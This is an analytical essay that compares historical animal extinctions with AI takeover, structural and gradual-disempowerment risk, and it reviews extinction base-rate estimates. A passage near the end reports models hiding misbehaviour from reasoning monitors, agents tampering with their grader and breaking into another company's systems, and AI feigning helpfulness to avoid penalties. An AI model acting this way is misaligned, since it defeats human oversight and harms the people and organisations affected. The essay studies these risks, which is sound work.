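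That is a fair description of the pigeon trade in the 1880s, but Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the word "structural" can sound as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. People do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX. Krueger granted the point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful. The case of the vaquita illustrates why both may be right, since fishers' choices depend heavily on the price of swim bladders, but officials still had choices of their own.

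A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggests a finer scale, taken from law: intent, oblique intent (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of harm), negligence (a risk somebody should have known about) and accident (harm nobody could have been expected to foresee). The animal cases cover most of this scale. The rats in Hawaii were an accident. The Ohio committee that saw no need to protect the pigeon in 1857 was perhaps negligent, and the traders of the 1880s were at least reckless. Legalising some gillnets again where a handful of vaquitas remain is also reckless, and close to oblique intent. The people who set the Tasmanian bounty intended the death of each thylacine and accepted the likely loss of the species.

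This scale measures what people knew and wanted, so it can't show how much difference their incentives made. Asking what would have happened under different circumstances helps to assess that.

### What would have saved the animals

**Replacing one actor** would not have helped the passenger pigeon. It might have helped the thylacine, since the government bounty passed by one vote. In Hawaii, one careless crew was enough to cause the damage, so one careful crew would have achieved little. Similarly, one reckless AI developer could be enough to cause harm if its system could spread by itself, and one careful developer might make little difference.

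**Uniting the powerful under a single authority** would probably have saved the passenger pigeon. That authority could have limited the catch and kept hunters out of the nesting colonies, which separate state laws failed to do. The Yangtze provides some evidence that unified control helps. China has closed the whole river to fishing, and finless porpoises there have increased, although the ban may be too recent to explain all of the increase. But a single authority may not want the animals alive. Tasmania's parliament governed the whole island and paid for thylacine carcasses. Clark's result on whales also shows that driving a species extinct can be profitable even for a sole owner.

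**Changing what the powerful valued** would have helped the baiji, whose supporters couldn't raise the money for their rescue plan in time. Mountain gorillas have increased partly because enough people cared about them. In other cases, better values would have achieved little. Ice age hunters who loved mammoths would still not have known how many were left on the continent, and the crews who carried rats to Hawaii didn't know what rats would do to the forest. The effect also depends on how many people change their minds. The pigeon trade would have ended if all the trappers and their customers had come to love the birds, but it would have gone on if only a few trappers had.

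**Removing some or all of the capability gap** would have saved the most animals. Two cases in which the gap was smaller provide rough evidence for this. Passenger pigeons survived centuries of netting before hunters had trains and telegraphs, and very large animals mostly survived the Neanderthals.

These results partly support the takeover reading, because in nearly every case the animals died out only because people could do things the animals couldn't resist. But this gap in ability can't explain why some species survived. Gorillas and passenger pigeons both faced people with modern transport and firearms, yet only gorillas survived, because the two cases differed in what people wanted and whether anyone could enforce it.

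I would call the causes of the ice age, moa and pigeon extinctions structural, and the causes of the thylacine's extinction mostly not structural. The baiji, vaquita and orangutans are mixed cases, because governments had some power to protect them but prioritized other things. All eight cases are one-sided in the way that a completed takeover would be.

### How the AI scenarios compare

Critch's best-known scenario, the "production web", begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that companies use it to replace most of their managers, and any company that doesn't falls behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow. Eventually they can mine, build and generate power without human workers. They also sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against them. By the time people are sure that the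 companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended to stop. The companies then use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch wrote several versions of his scenario. In one, engineers are the first to automate their work, and in another, banks and regulators try to adapt. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives them. In the version where regulators demand better reports, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries lose business until they do the same.

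The contest between countries resembles the failure to protect the passenger pigeon, which crossed the borders of every state that passed a law to protect it. The ending is closer to what happened to orangutans, whose forest became more valuable to an industry that had no use for them. Unlike the orangutans, though, people are the companies' shareholders, customers and regulators for most of the story.

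Another of Critch's scenarios has no close animal equivalent, because the victims build the weapons and choose to rely on them. Two countries each set up an automatic system to retaliate with overwhelming force if the other attacks. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. This would have been less likely with a more reliable detector, but also if the two countries hadn't depended on such threats.

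In 2024 Critch estimated the chance of a similar process, which he calls extinction by "industrial dehumanization". Machines gradually take over enough industries to sustain an economy without people, and humanity dies out through pollution, lack of resources, war or all three. He gave this a 50% chance, an estimate quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). He thought people would most likely cede control between 2030 and 2040, and that the last of them would die between 2040 and 2050. He also gave a chance of about 35% that humanity would go extinct after losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence systems, for a total of 85%. These are one researcher's judgements, and few of the steps have a precedent to check them against.

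Critch expects an increasingly powerful minority, perhaps 1% to 10% of people, to accept humanity's replacement by machines. Nothing like this happened in the animal cases. Such acceptance also makes industrial dehumanization less purely structural than the production web, because some of the people involved would know where the process was leading and be content with it.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to want that outcome. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to paying for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep some of the population cooperative. Voting and consumer choice also help, but they work alongside this dependence. If AI systems could do all the work, companies and governments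 would have less reason to look after people. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

These losses could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the profits to lobby against worker protections. If a government supported everyone with taxes on AI companies, people would be fed, but they would depend more on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food or land. They think absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction.

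None of the eight cases resembles the first stage of this process. People never relied on moa or mammoths to run their society, so the animals had no such protection to lose. Horses are a better comparison, since their numbers fell sharply when cars replaced them. The later stage, when AI systems outbid people for land and energy, looks much more like what happened in Borneo. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats both gradual disempowerment and Bales's takeover scenario as close to what it calls loss of control. People who had been through one of them might find it hard to tell which it was.

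#### People as participants

Human institutions would cause much of the displacement of people. Companies would buy the systems, governments would compete to develop them, and individuals would prefer AI advice or companionship when it was cheaper or better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people would face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they faced it from AI systems working alone. If those teams won by producing work that matched human values less well, humans would be the early winners.

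This participation gives people ways to resist that the animals lacked. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios portray people as too passive. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as strikes, political movements or hostile public opinion. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so AI is unlikely to spread everywhere in the same way.

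That is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend those companies. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments could use AI to detect and suppress protest before it became a threat. The pigeon's defenders had political rights, newspapers and a sympathetic public, and still acted too late. People resisting disempowerment would at least be defending themselves, a stronger motive than most of the pigeon's defenders had.

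#### Gradual and sudden catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides possible AI catastrophes into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and comes from a single very powerful AI system. The system's influence reaches nearly everything at once, and each gain in power makes the next one easier. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many smaller harms from different AI systems, each affecting only part of society. The harms interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a collapse.

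In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, false information has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated many jobs, and AI-assisted hackers have grown bolder. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and countries that no longer trust each other go to war. A society without the earlier problems might have survived the blackout.

The thylacine may have died out in a similar way, if competition from sheep had already weakened it before the government bounty began. Ice age mammals may have faced hunters and a changing climate at the same time. These cases support the idea that a weakened population can die out from something it would otherwise survive. They don't show that human society would fail to recover, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more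 interconnected.

The usual example of a decisive catastrophe is a single misaligned system. Kasirzadeh uses Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips might kill people to stop them switching it off or to use their atoms. None of the extinctions in the table had such a unified or fast cause. The thylacine comes closest in motive, because farmers killed it for getting in the way of something they wanted. The smallpox campaign comes closest in organisation, because it had a single worldwide plan and people searching for the last cases. But its organisers wanted to eradicate the virus, while the paperclip system's goal would not concern whether humanity existed.

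The extinctions do offer a precedent for one detail of the paperclip scenario. Kasirzadeh says that natural systems contain checks, such as predators starving when their prey runs out, and that a superintelligent system would lack them. Ice age hunters escaped that check by switching to other food, and it never applied to the fishers who drowned vaquitas, because they didn't depend on vaquitas for food.

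### What each reading implies for prevention

If the takeover reading is right, the priority is to prevent any AI system with harmful goals from gaining power that people can't take back. This requires learning to give systems better goals, testing them, and limiting what they can do until the tests are reliable. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control like that used for nuclear weapons, including international monitoring and rapid-response plans.

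For accumulative risks, she recommends many bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for danger across the banking system. Regular counts might have helped the passenger pigeon. But the vaquita kept declining even though few wild animals have been monitored better, so these bodies would also need somebody who can act on their warnings.

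The structural reading puts more weight on competition. Critch wants governments to reduce the pressure to produce ever more and to help companies cooperate. He also wants to strengthen industries that exist to serve people, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses keep an interest in human survival. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the economy that AI controls, requiring people to make certain decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They regard limits on AI influence as stopgaps. If only one country adopted strict limits, its citizens might stay in charge but the country might lose ground to others, which is the same problem the pigeon's protectors faced.

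Few disasters depend on a single failure, so these measures can support each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to extinction into four steps: a first dangerous event, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure to survive or recover. Evidence that one step could happen isn't evidence for the whole path. Blocking an essential step blocks that path, although others may remain. The baiji had fishing bans, reserves and a lake set aside for it, and any one of these might have saved the species if it had worked.

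On both readings, it matters whether well-meaning individual AI systems would be enough to prevent harm. Kulveit and colleagues say they would not, because each system could do what its users asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. For example, an AI assistant that faithfully served a pigeon hunter would have told him where to find the next colony.

The production web doesn't quite prove this, because its individual systems are arguably misaligned already. Training shaped the companies' goals for productivity, and nobody fully understands those goals. One objection to the story is that a company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as quickly, but it's unclear why it would use its resources to make their planet uninhabitable.

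Which risk the extinctions resemble depends on whom the AI systems serve. Moa hunters provided well for their own families, but together they destroyed a food supply that all the families needed. AI systems loyal only to their own users could do the same to anything people share, including a stable climate or peace between countries. Restraint by any one system would change little. The systems might avoid this harm if they could make agreements on their users' behalf and check that others kept them, which the moa hunters had no way to do. Capable AI could make such agreements easier to write and monitor.

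Systems that cared about people in general would have another reason to seek those agreements. But a few such systems wouldn't be enough if companies could gain an advantage by using ones that didn't care, just as a few merciful trappers weren't enough. Either nearly all the powerful systems would have to care about people, or somebody would need the power to restrain the rest.

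## Whether AI would stand to people as people stood to these animals

Comparing people to moa or vaquitas assumes that AI could do to us what people did to those animals, and would have as little reason to hold back. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers questioned both assumptions in a 2023 magazine essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI acting alone can do none of these. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely but not impossible, and would rather governments addressed surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

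### Intelligence and shared knowledge

According to the second species argument, humans are dominant because of their superior cognitive abilities. Richards and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't determine which species die out. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Many scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared, including many that were probably more intelligent than plants.

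The plants show that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but not that intelligence makes little difference to a species that has it. They also suggest that enough fairly stupid machinery could make the world less habitable. Richards and colleagues partly agree, since they think flawed, not very intelligent AI is more likely than superintelligence to kill millions of people, for example if a government connected it to nuclear weapons.

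A better objection is that human power comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation rather than individual intelligence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares a Stone Age genius with an ordinary American of today. The genius might need a day to fetch water, while the American can order drinks from overseas, having inherited the discoveries of everyone who lived between them and being able to coordinate with strangers through banks and the internet. On this view, an AI system slightly smarter than any person would still be far weaker than humanity. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

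The animal cases support Grace's account. Passenger pigeons survived centuries of netting, then collapsed once hunters had trains and telegraphs, although these hunters were no more intelligent than earlier generations. But the account changes the explanation for the capability gap between AI and people more than the gap's likely size, because Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. AI systems can also work in large numbers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single famous mathematical problem in September 2026.

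Grace also argues, and this is harder to answer, that much of a person's power comes from what society allows them to do, such as own property, hold a job or run for office. People may not give AI systems these rights, whereas mammoth hunters didn't need mammoths to grant them anything. The money AI systems earn currently goes to their owners.

### What AI still needs from people

Richards and colleagues make a similar point about physical resources. AI systems could not keep running without people to mine metals, make chips, build power plants and data centres, and lay cables. A superintelligent system would presumably know this, they argue, and would protect people much as we have reason to protect the plants that produce our oxygen. They therefore expect mutualism, a relationship in which both sides benefit, to be far more likely than competition.

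People still do most of this physical work in late 2026. They also still have a large say in which AI systems get deployed, funded and copied, as Lo and Zhao point out. No animal in the earlier cases had this kind of power over people. The settlers of New Zealand ate moa, but they could live without them.

People's hold over AI is weaker than it looks, though. AI depends only on the people who run mines, factories and power grids, who are far fewer than eight billion. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system that still needed human labour could also pay for it, or gain influence over political leaders. Richards and colleagues reply that full automation would take a long time, and that people could intervene at each major step. But if gradual disempowerment is a real danger, companies and governments might take each of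 those steps willingly.

People can also fail to look after something they need. The moa hunters relied on moa for food and still hunted them to extinction. Many competing AI systems could treat people the same way, each relying on human work but gaining little by protecting the people who do it.

### How selective repair could favour helpful AI

Lo and Zhao, who work on finance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a model to find out when dependence on people would lead AI to benefit them. They treat AI systems as populations that multiply and compete. All the copies of one family of AI models form a "lineage". Each copy either spends part of its resources on something useful to people or uses everything to make more copies. The systems don't have to intend anything, because whatever behaviour produces more copies becomes more common, and that can include helpful behaviour.

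1. In a normal period, helpful copies multiply more slowly than selfish ones, because helping uses up resources.

2. Occasionally something disables every copy in a lineage at once, such as a flaw in their shared software or a power failure.

3. People repair some of the copies, and they favour the ones that have been useful.

4. A lineage with no helpful copies gets little or no repair and may die out, however fast it grew before. A lineage with some helpful copies survives and goes on multiplying.

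Helping people therefore works like insurance. Suppose a breakdown happens in one period out of 20, helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, and people repair every helpful copy and no others. A lineage that never helps dies out in the first breakdown. Over 100 periods with five breakdowns, a lineage in which half the copies help ends up about five times as large as one in which all of them help. The mixed lineage loses half its copies in each breakdown but grows faster between breakdowns.

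If repair is the only thing people offer, the share of helpful behaviour that natural selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*R*/(2*s* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a breakdown in each period and *c* is the cost of helping. People repair a helpful copy with probability *s*, which is more than a half, and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. *R* is the AI's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to repair it. A result below zero means that selection favours no help at all. With the same figures for breakdowns and costs as above, the formula gives these results:

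| Chance that people repair a helpful copy (*s*) | AI's capacity for self-repair (*R*) | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 100% | 20% | 31% |
| 90% | 0% | 38% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, AI depends on people completely, yet selection still favours copies that don't help. People make too many mistakes about which copies to repair, so selfish copies often get repaired without having helped. Making humanity richer doesn't give a lineage an advantage either if people use the extra wealth to repair all systems equally, because its competitors benefit just as much. Richards and colleagues' argument from dependence leaves out the condition that repairs must go mainly to copies that helped. People can do better by adding rewards in normal times. If the extra reward for helpful copies makes up for what they lose by helping,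 selection favours helping all the time.

The insurance also depends on copies in the same lineage behaving differently from one another. If they all acted alike, selection would generally favour either always helping or never helping. This could matter in practice because copies of one model often behave alike.

### How that protection could disappear

Lo and Zhao describe three ways in which AI could stop benefiting from being helpful.

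**AI becomes better at repairing itself.** An AI lineage can spend resources on its own backups and repair systems instead of on helping people. Once backups and repair give it more protection for the same resources, selection favours ending the help altogether. In the model this change is abrupt, and the lineage still spends resources on protection but no longer gets it from people.

**AI becomes more numerous.** If people can only do a fixed amount of repair work, each copy gets less of it as the number of copies grows. Suppose people always choose correctly and AI's own repair capacity starts at 10% of theirs. With the figures above, selection favours AI that gives no help once there are a little over five times as many copies, even if self-repair technology hasn't improved. For this to last, AI must be able to keep growing without human repair.

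**People stop checking which systems are helpful.** Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so each person has an incentive to leave it to others. The pigeon trappers faced the same problem. Lo and Zhao model it as natural selection among humans, which would take generations. But companies already have the same incentive to buy the cheapest system without checking how it affects everyone else, and laws or shared testing bodies could change that incentive much faster than evolution could.

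Some helpful behaviour might survive but be too little to keep people alive. In one set of simulations, more than 32% of AI behaviour had to be helpful for the human population to be able to keep growing regardless of the number of AI systems. The 1,000 runs differed only in when breakdowns happened, and helpful behaviour passed that level within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one of the other runs, breakdowns were rare early on, AI multiplied quickly, and the human population headed towards zero.

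In the model, people do better if AI can't repair itself at all. As the number of people falls, they do less repair work, so breakdowns shrink the AI population and people can recover. Ice age hunters avoided a similar limit by eating other food, and AI could avoid this one by learning to maintain itself.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has good estimates of their inputs. The model still gives good reason to doubt that dependence automatically protects people, or that any protection it gives will last.

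### Competition for electricity, water and land

Richards and colleagues say that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply the resources AI uses. But people can supply one user at another's expense. Tasmania's sheep, for example, depended completely on farmers, yet they may have left thylacines hungry by eating the grass that the thylacines' prey fed on.

Data centres use electricity, land and often water for cooling, so there is already some competition for these resources, mostly between the companies that run data centres and other local users. In 2023, Richards and colleagues called AI's carbon emissions minuscule compared with those of the whole computing sector, and expected AI's energy efficiency to improve dramatically. They wrote before companies built many of the data centres that AI now uses, so their judgement is a poor guide to late 2026.

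Nothing suggests that this competition now threatens anyone's survival. It also differs greatly from what happened to orangutans, because the people who lose out can object, vote or refuse planning permission. It could become more dangerous if AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and electricity and no longer needed anyone's approval.

### AI as an invasive species

Bengio and colleagues think invasive species may be a better comparison for AI than predators, because a predator that needs its prey has some reason not to finish it off. Predators and prey also have different niches, or ways of making a living, whereas AI companies explicitly design their systems to do what people do. When an invader has large advantages in the same niche, the native species usually ends up in a diminished role, if it survives.

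This comparison is useful because, unlike the other animal cases, it involves being replaced at work. People didn't kill mammoths or vaquitas to take over their work. Most people get their food and housing by working, so a competitor that did all their work better and more cheaply could take away their living without attacking them. Whether people lost their living would depend on who received the profits.

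But AI and people need different things to survive. People need food and clean air, while AI needs computer chips. Invasive species also do much of their damage in ways other than competing for resources, as when rats ate the seeds of Hawaii's forests. And they spread without the native species choosing them, whereas AI has so far spread because people wanted to use it.

### What happened to the Neanderthals

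Neanderthals are probably the closest example of a species that lost its niche to a more capable competitor. They originated in Eurasia around 400,000 years ago, made tools and hunted large animals. Modern humans had spread across Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago, and the last Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* groups the proposed explanations under population size, environment, competition and interbreeding, and several of them could be right at once.

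Competition with modern humans fits the timing of the Neanderthals' disappearance, and ecologists have long argued that two species can't share exactly the same niche indefinitely in a uniform environment. But *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports no good evidence that modern humans and Neanderthals fought each other directly. Modern humans might have displaced Neanderthals simply by occupying the best places first.

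Climate alone probably didn't wipe out the Neanderthals. The same study found that the area suitable for them stayed stable or grew while their population fell, although some groups may have been stuck in places that were getting worse. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a model of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago in which climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming population of modern humans grew large.

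**Small numbers** would have worsened any other problem the Neanderthals faced. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* reports that estimates of their total population range from about 5,000 to 150,000. Its simulation of Neanderthals in Spain and Portugal suggests that a dense population with a high birth rate and an advanced culture should have survived there unless something made it collapse suddenly.

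The genetic evidence is mixed. *What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026) reports that most Neanderthals who lived between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago came from a single lineage and had very similar DNA. But *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* (Choi, 2026) reports that some groups in northwestern Europe were surprisingly diverse. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes DNA from 27 individuals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago, which showed almost no mating between first cousins or closer relatives. Inbreeding may have weakened some Neanderthals, but it doesn't explain why this group disappeared.

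Modern humans and Neanderthals certainly interbred. People outside Africa today get 1–2% of their ancestry from Neanderthals, and Neanderthals got roughly 3% of theirs from modern humans, according to *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins* (2026). Small groups of modern humans could have absorbed the Neanderthals by repeatedly joining them. If newcomers made up 1% of the parents in each generation (an invented figure), Neanderthal ancestry would fall to 2% after about 390 generations, or nearly 10,000 years. The last Neanderthals disappeared only four to six thousand years after modern humans spread, so absorption would have required more newcomers or an earlier start. The low share of modern human ancestry in Neanderthals also suggests that absorption doesn't fully explain their disappearance.

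If competition was a main cause of their extinction, the Neanderthals are a more worrying precedent than the mammoths. They could plan, make weapons and probably communicate with their rivals to some extent, and they were much closer to modern humans than a porpoise is. Denser populations and a more developed culture may have been enough for modern humans to outcompete them. But researchers still disagree about the cause, so the case is weak evidence. Some Neanderthals also have living descendants, a partly gentler outcome that has no biological equivalent for AI. The nearest thing to it is Altman's proposal that people and machines merge.

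### People as the makers of AI

Mammoths could not influence what hunters wanted, whereas developers choose what data to train an AI system on, what behaviour to reward and whether to release it. They can also test it, switch it off or decide not to build it.

Grace gives some reasons to think AI systems could use this power well. AI trained on human examples may learn human values fairly accurately, much as image generators learned to draw faces without leaving out the nose. Small remaining differences might matter no more than the differences between people's values. Customers also have reasons to avoid systems that pursue their goals too aggressively, just as employers often prefer workers who follow the rules. But Grace expects the market to produce systems that are more independent than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

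Bengio and colleagues are much less confident. Developers can't write down everything they would find unacceptable, and a system may learn a goal that matches theirs in training but not afterward. A system that wanted to avoid being switched off might also pretend to share their goals until it was strong enough to resist.

Punishing bad behaviour can make this problem worse. In Lo and Zhao's model, people penalise selfish systems by letting them make fewer copies. Suppose genuinely helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Suppose also that the people who check the systems are wrong 10% of the time. Genuinely helping is the best strategy only if the penalty cuts growth by between about 12% and 56%. Systems do better by ignoring people if the penalty is lighter, and by pretending if it is heavier, because people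 sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but don't punish successful pretenders.

Developers have already seen behaviour of this kind. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

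The effects of good training may not last if people later lose control over which systems multiply. Suppose that being fully helpful makes a system multiply 5% less in each AI generation, and that people no longer favour helpful systems. After 50 AI generations, which might pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value. If people kept repairing helpful systems first, the decline would be much slower and could stop before helpful behaviour disappeared.

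#### Whether competition would let developers be careful

Companies may not use the control they have over AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and governments also want it for military power. A company that spends an extra year on safety tests could lose customers to one that doesn't. Competition also rewards systems that can do more without supervision, and those systems are harder to control. A few people want AI to replace humanity.

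Developers competing in this way are still making choices, and they are much better placed than the pigeon trappers were because there are fewer of them, they know about the danger, and they can talk to one another and to governments. Bengio and colleagues think global coordination is the only way out of the race. They also propose building "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could help with research and check the plans of other systems for danger. If it provided enough of the benefits people want from AI, countries might find it easier to agree on limits for other AI systems.

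#### Bargaining with AI

People could also negotiate with AI. Grace (2023) asks why we don't trade with ants, which could clean pipes or look for leaks for us. A colony of a million ants could perhaps sweep a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. We don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want. Even a simple warning to leave the house before somebody kills them would benefit both sides. Similarly, vaquitas would have been much safer if fishers could have told them where the nets were, and most fishers would have been glad to do so.

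AI can already talk to people, so an inability to communicate wouldn't prevent deals between them. But Grace accepts that people might eventually have less to offer AI than ants could offer people. Bengio and colleagues add that agreements tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. A self-preserving AI might keep a deal only until it could take over. Groups of people have always been able to talk to one another, yet much weaker groups have usually fared badly.

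### Which differences weaken the precedent most

The differences below are ordered from most to least important. A difference matters more if it can prevent a dangerous gap in power from opening than if it only helps while the gap is small.

1. **People make AI.** They can shape what it wants before it is powerful, or decide not to give it power at all. This weakens the extinctions as a precedent for AI takeover more than as one for structural risk, because in a structural disaster the makers' own competition does much of the damage.

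2. **AI needs people.** This is a strong protection in 2026, but businesses make money by automating the very work it depends on.

3. **People can bargain.** This is most useful while people still have something to offer or the means to enforce a deal. It could also help developers and governments agree on limits, which would make the first advantage easier to use.

4. **Human power comes mostly from culture.** This makes a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system less likely. It offers little reassurance about thousands of systems that share what they learn.

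AI, however, would share more of people's niche than people shared with most of these animals. People killed most of them without being able to do what the animals did, while companies are building AI to do nearly everything that makes people useful to one another.

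## What extinction rates can say about the chance of human extinction

The differences between AI and people that weaken the precedent are hard to quantify. Extinctions are easier to count, and two writers have used such counts to think about how dangerous AI might be. Both rely on a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to a future one to give a starting estimate of its probability. A forecaster divides the number of events in the set that had the outcome by the total, then adjusts for whatever is different this time. If, for example, 30 of 100 past bridge projects had run over budget, a planner might start with a 30% chance that the next one will, and raise it if the site is difficult.

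Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that forecasts based on past cases are usually more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand. Critics reply that this method leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a different set of past events. Freitas-Groff thinks a base rate should be only a starting point for discussion. Comparing several sets at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on, and he finds that the estimated danger from AI rises with the weight a forecaster gives to what people did to animals.

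### An estimate from newly capable species

Freitas-Groff asks what share of existing species die out when a much more capable one appears. His estimates of the chance of human extinction in the first fifty years of superhuman AI run from 0 to 67%. The highest comes from the share of megafauna genera that disappeared after people arrived. The lowest comes from the finding that plant-eating mammals people introduced to islands didn't make the local birds more likely to die out.

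The weighted arithmetic mean of these estimates is 6.69%, nearly thirteen times the weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. They differ because an arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest numbers, while a geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff calculates from odds, gives the small ones much more influence. For two estimates of 50% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 25% and the geometric mean about 3%.

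Most of the small numbers come from a single adjustment. People are the only great ape, and the only primate, known to have caused widespread extinctions. Freitas-Groff therefore adds versions of each human figure divided by eight, for the number of great ape species, and by 450, for the number of primates:

| Share of species lost | People alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
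| Megafauna, after people arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, after people arrived | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over the next century | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.04% |

He also had to decide how much of the damage would happen within fifty years, since people took millennia to drive the megafauna extinct. He gave equal weight to two assumptions, neither of which has much evidence behind it. In one, AI changes the world no faster than a new species does, and causes practically no extinctions in that time. In the other, the pace depends on how much computation AI performs, and fifty years is long enough for all of the damage to happen.

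Freitas-Groff separately estimated the share of resources that a newly capable species takes over, using figures such as the half of the world's land that people use. The arithmetic mean is 5.99% and the geometric mean is 0.0141%. He then combined the species figures with other reference classes, including asteroids, earlier inventions, faulty products, and the power of governments and companies. He puts the starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He estimates that AI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources, with averages from about 16% to 26%.

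He concludes that AI control over the world is likely to be far more extensive than the odds of extinction would suggest. The high figures for control come from classes other than species, such as forecasts of how much work AI will automate. In the species class, the arithmetic means for resources and extinction are almost equal, and the geometric mean is lower for resources. Control in this sense need not mean that people lose out, because AI could manage a large share of the economy on their behalf.

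Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and invites readers to adjust the numbers. For example, a reader might start at 6.69%, or odds of about 7 to 93, and think that people's ability to design AI cuts the odds of extinction by a factor of four (an invented figure). The probability would then fall to a little under 2%. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking the species figures are too low, because AI might improve itself.

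### What dangerous causes have in common

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, uses extinctions less directly and starts with disasters that struck people. Steinhardt found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as frequent, which implies a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

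Extending that pattern to 100% would be a mistake, because it implies that human extinction happens about once every 5,000 years, and our species has lasted about 300,000. Human history includes many catastrophes but no human extinction, so any record of extinctions has to come from other species.

Steinhardt looked for features that dangerous causes of extinction share. He found three main groups of causes: natural events that are already very large, organisms that copy themselves and are new to their victims, and people acting together to get land, resources or power. A species that causes another's extinction is usually one that the victim has had no chance to adapt to and that can survive without the victim. AI meets the first condition but not yet the second, because it still needs people.

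AI can also copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps coordinate in much larger groups than people can. But Steinhardt notes that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale, and that AI could help prevent famines. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The 10 points are his own judgement, and he doesn't use any extinction rate in the calculation.

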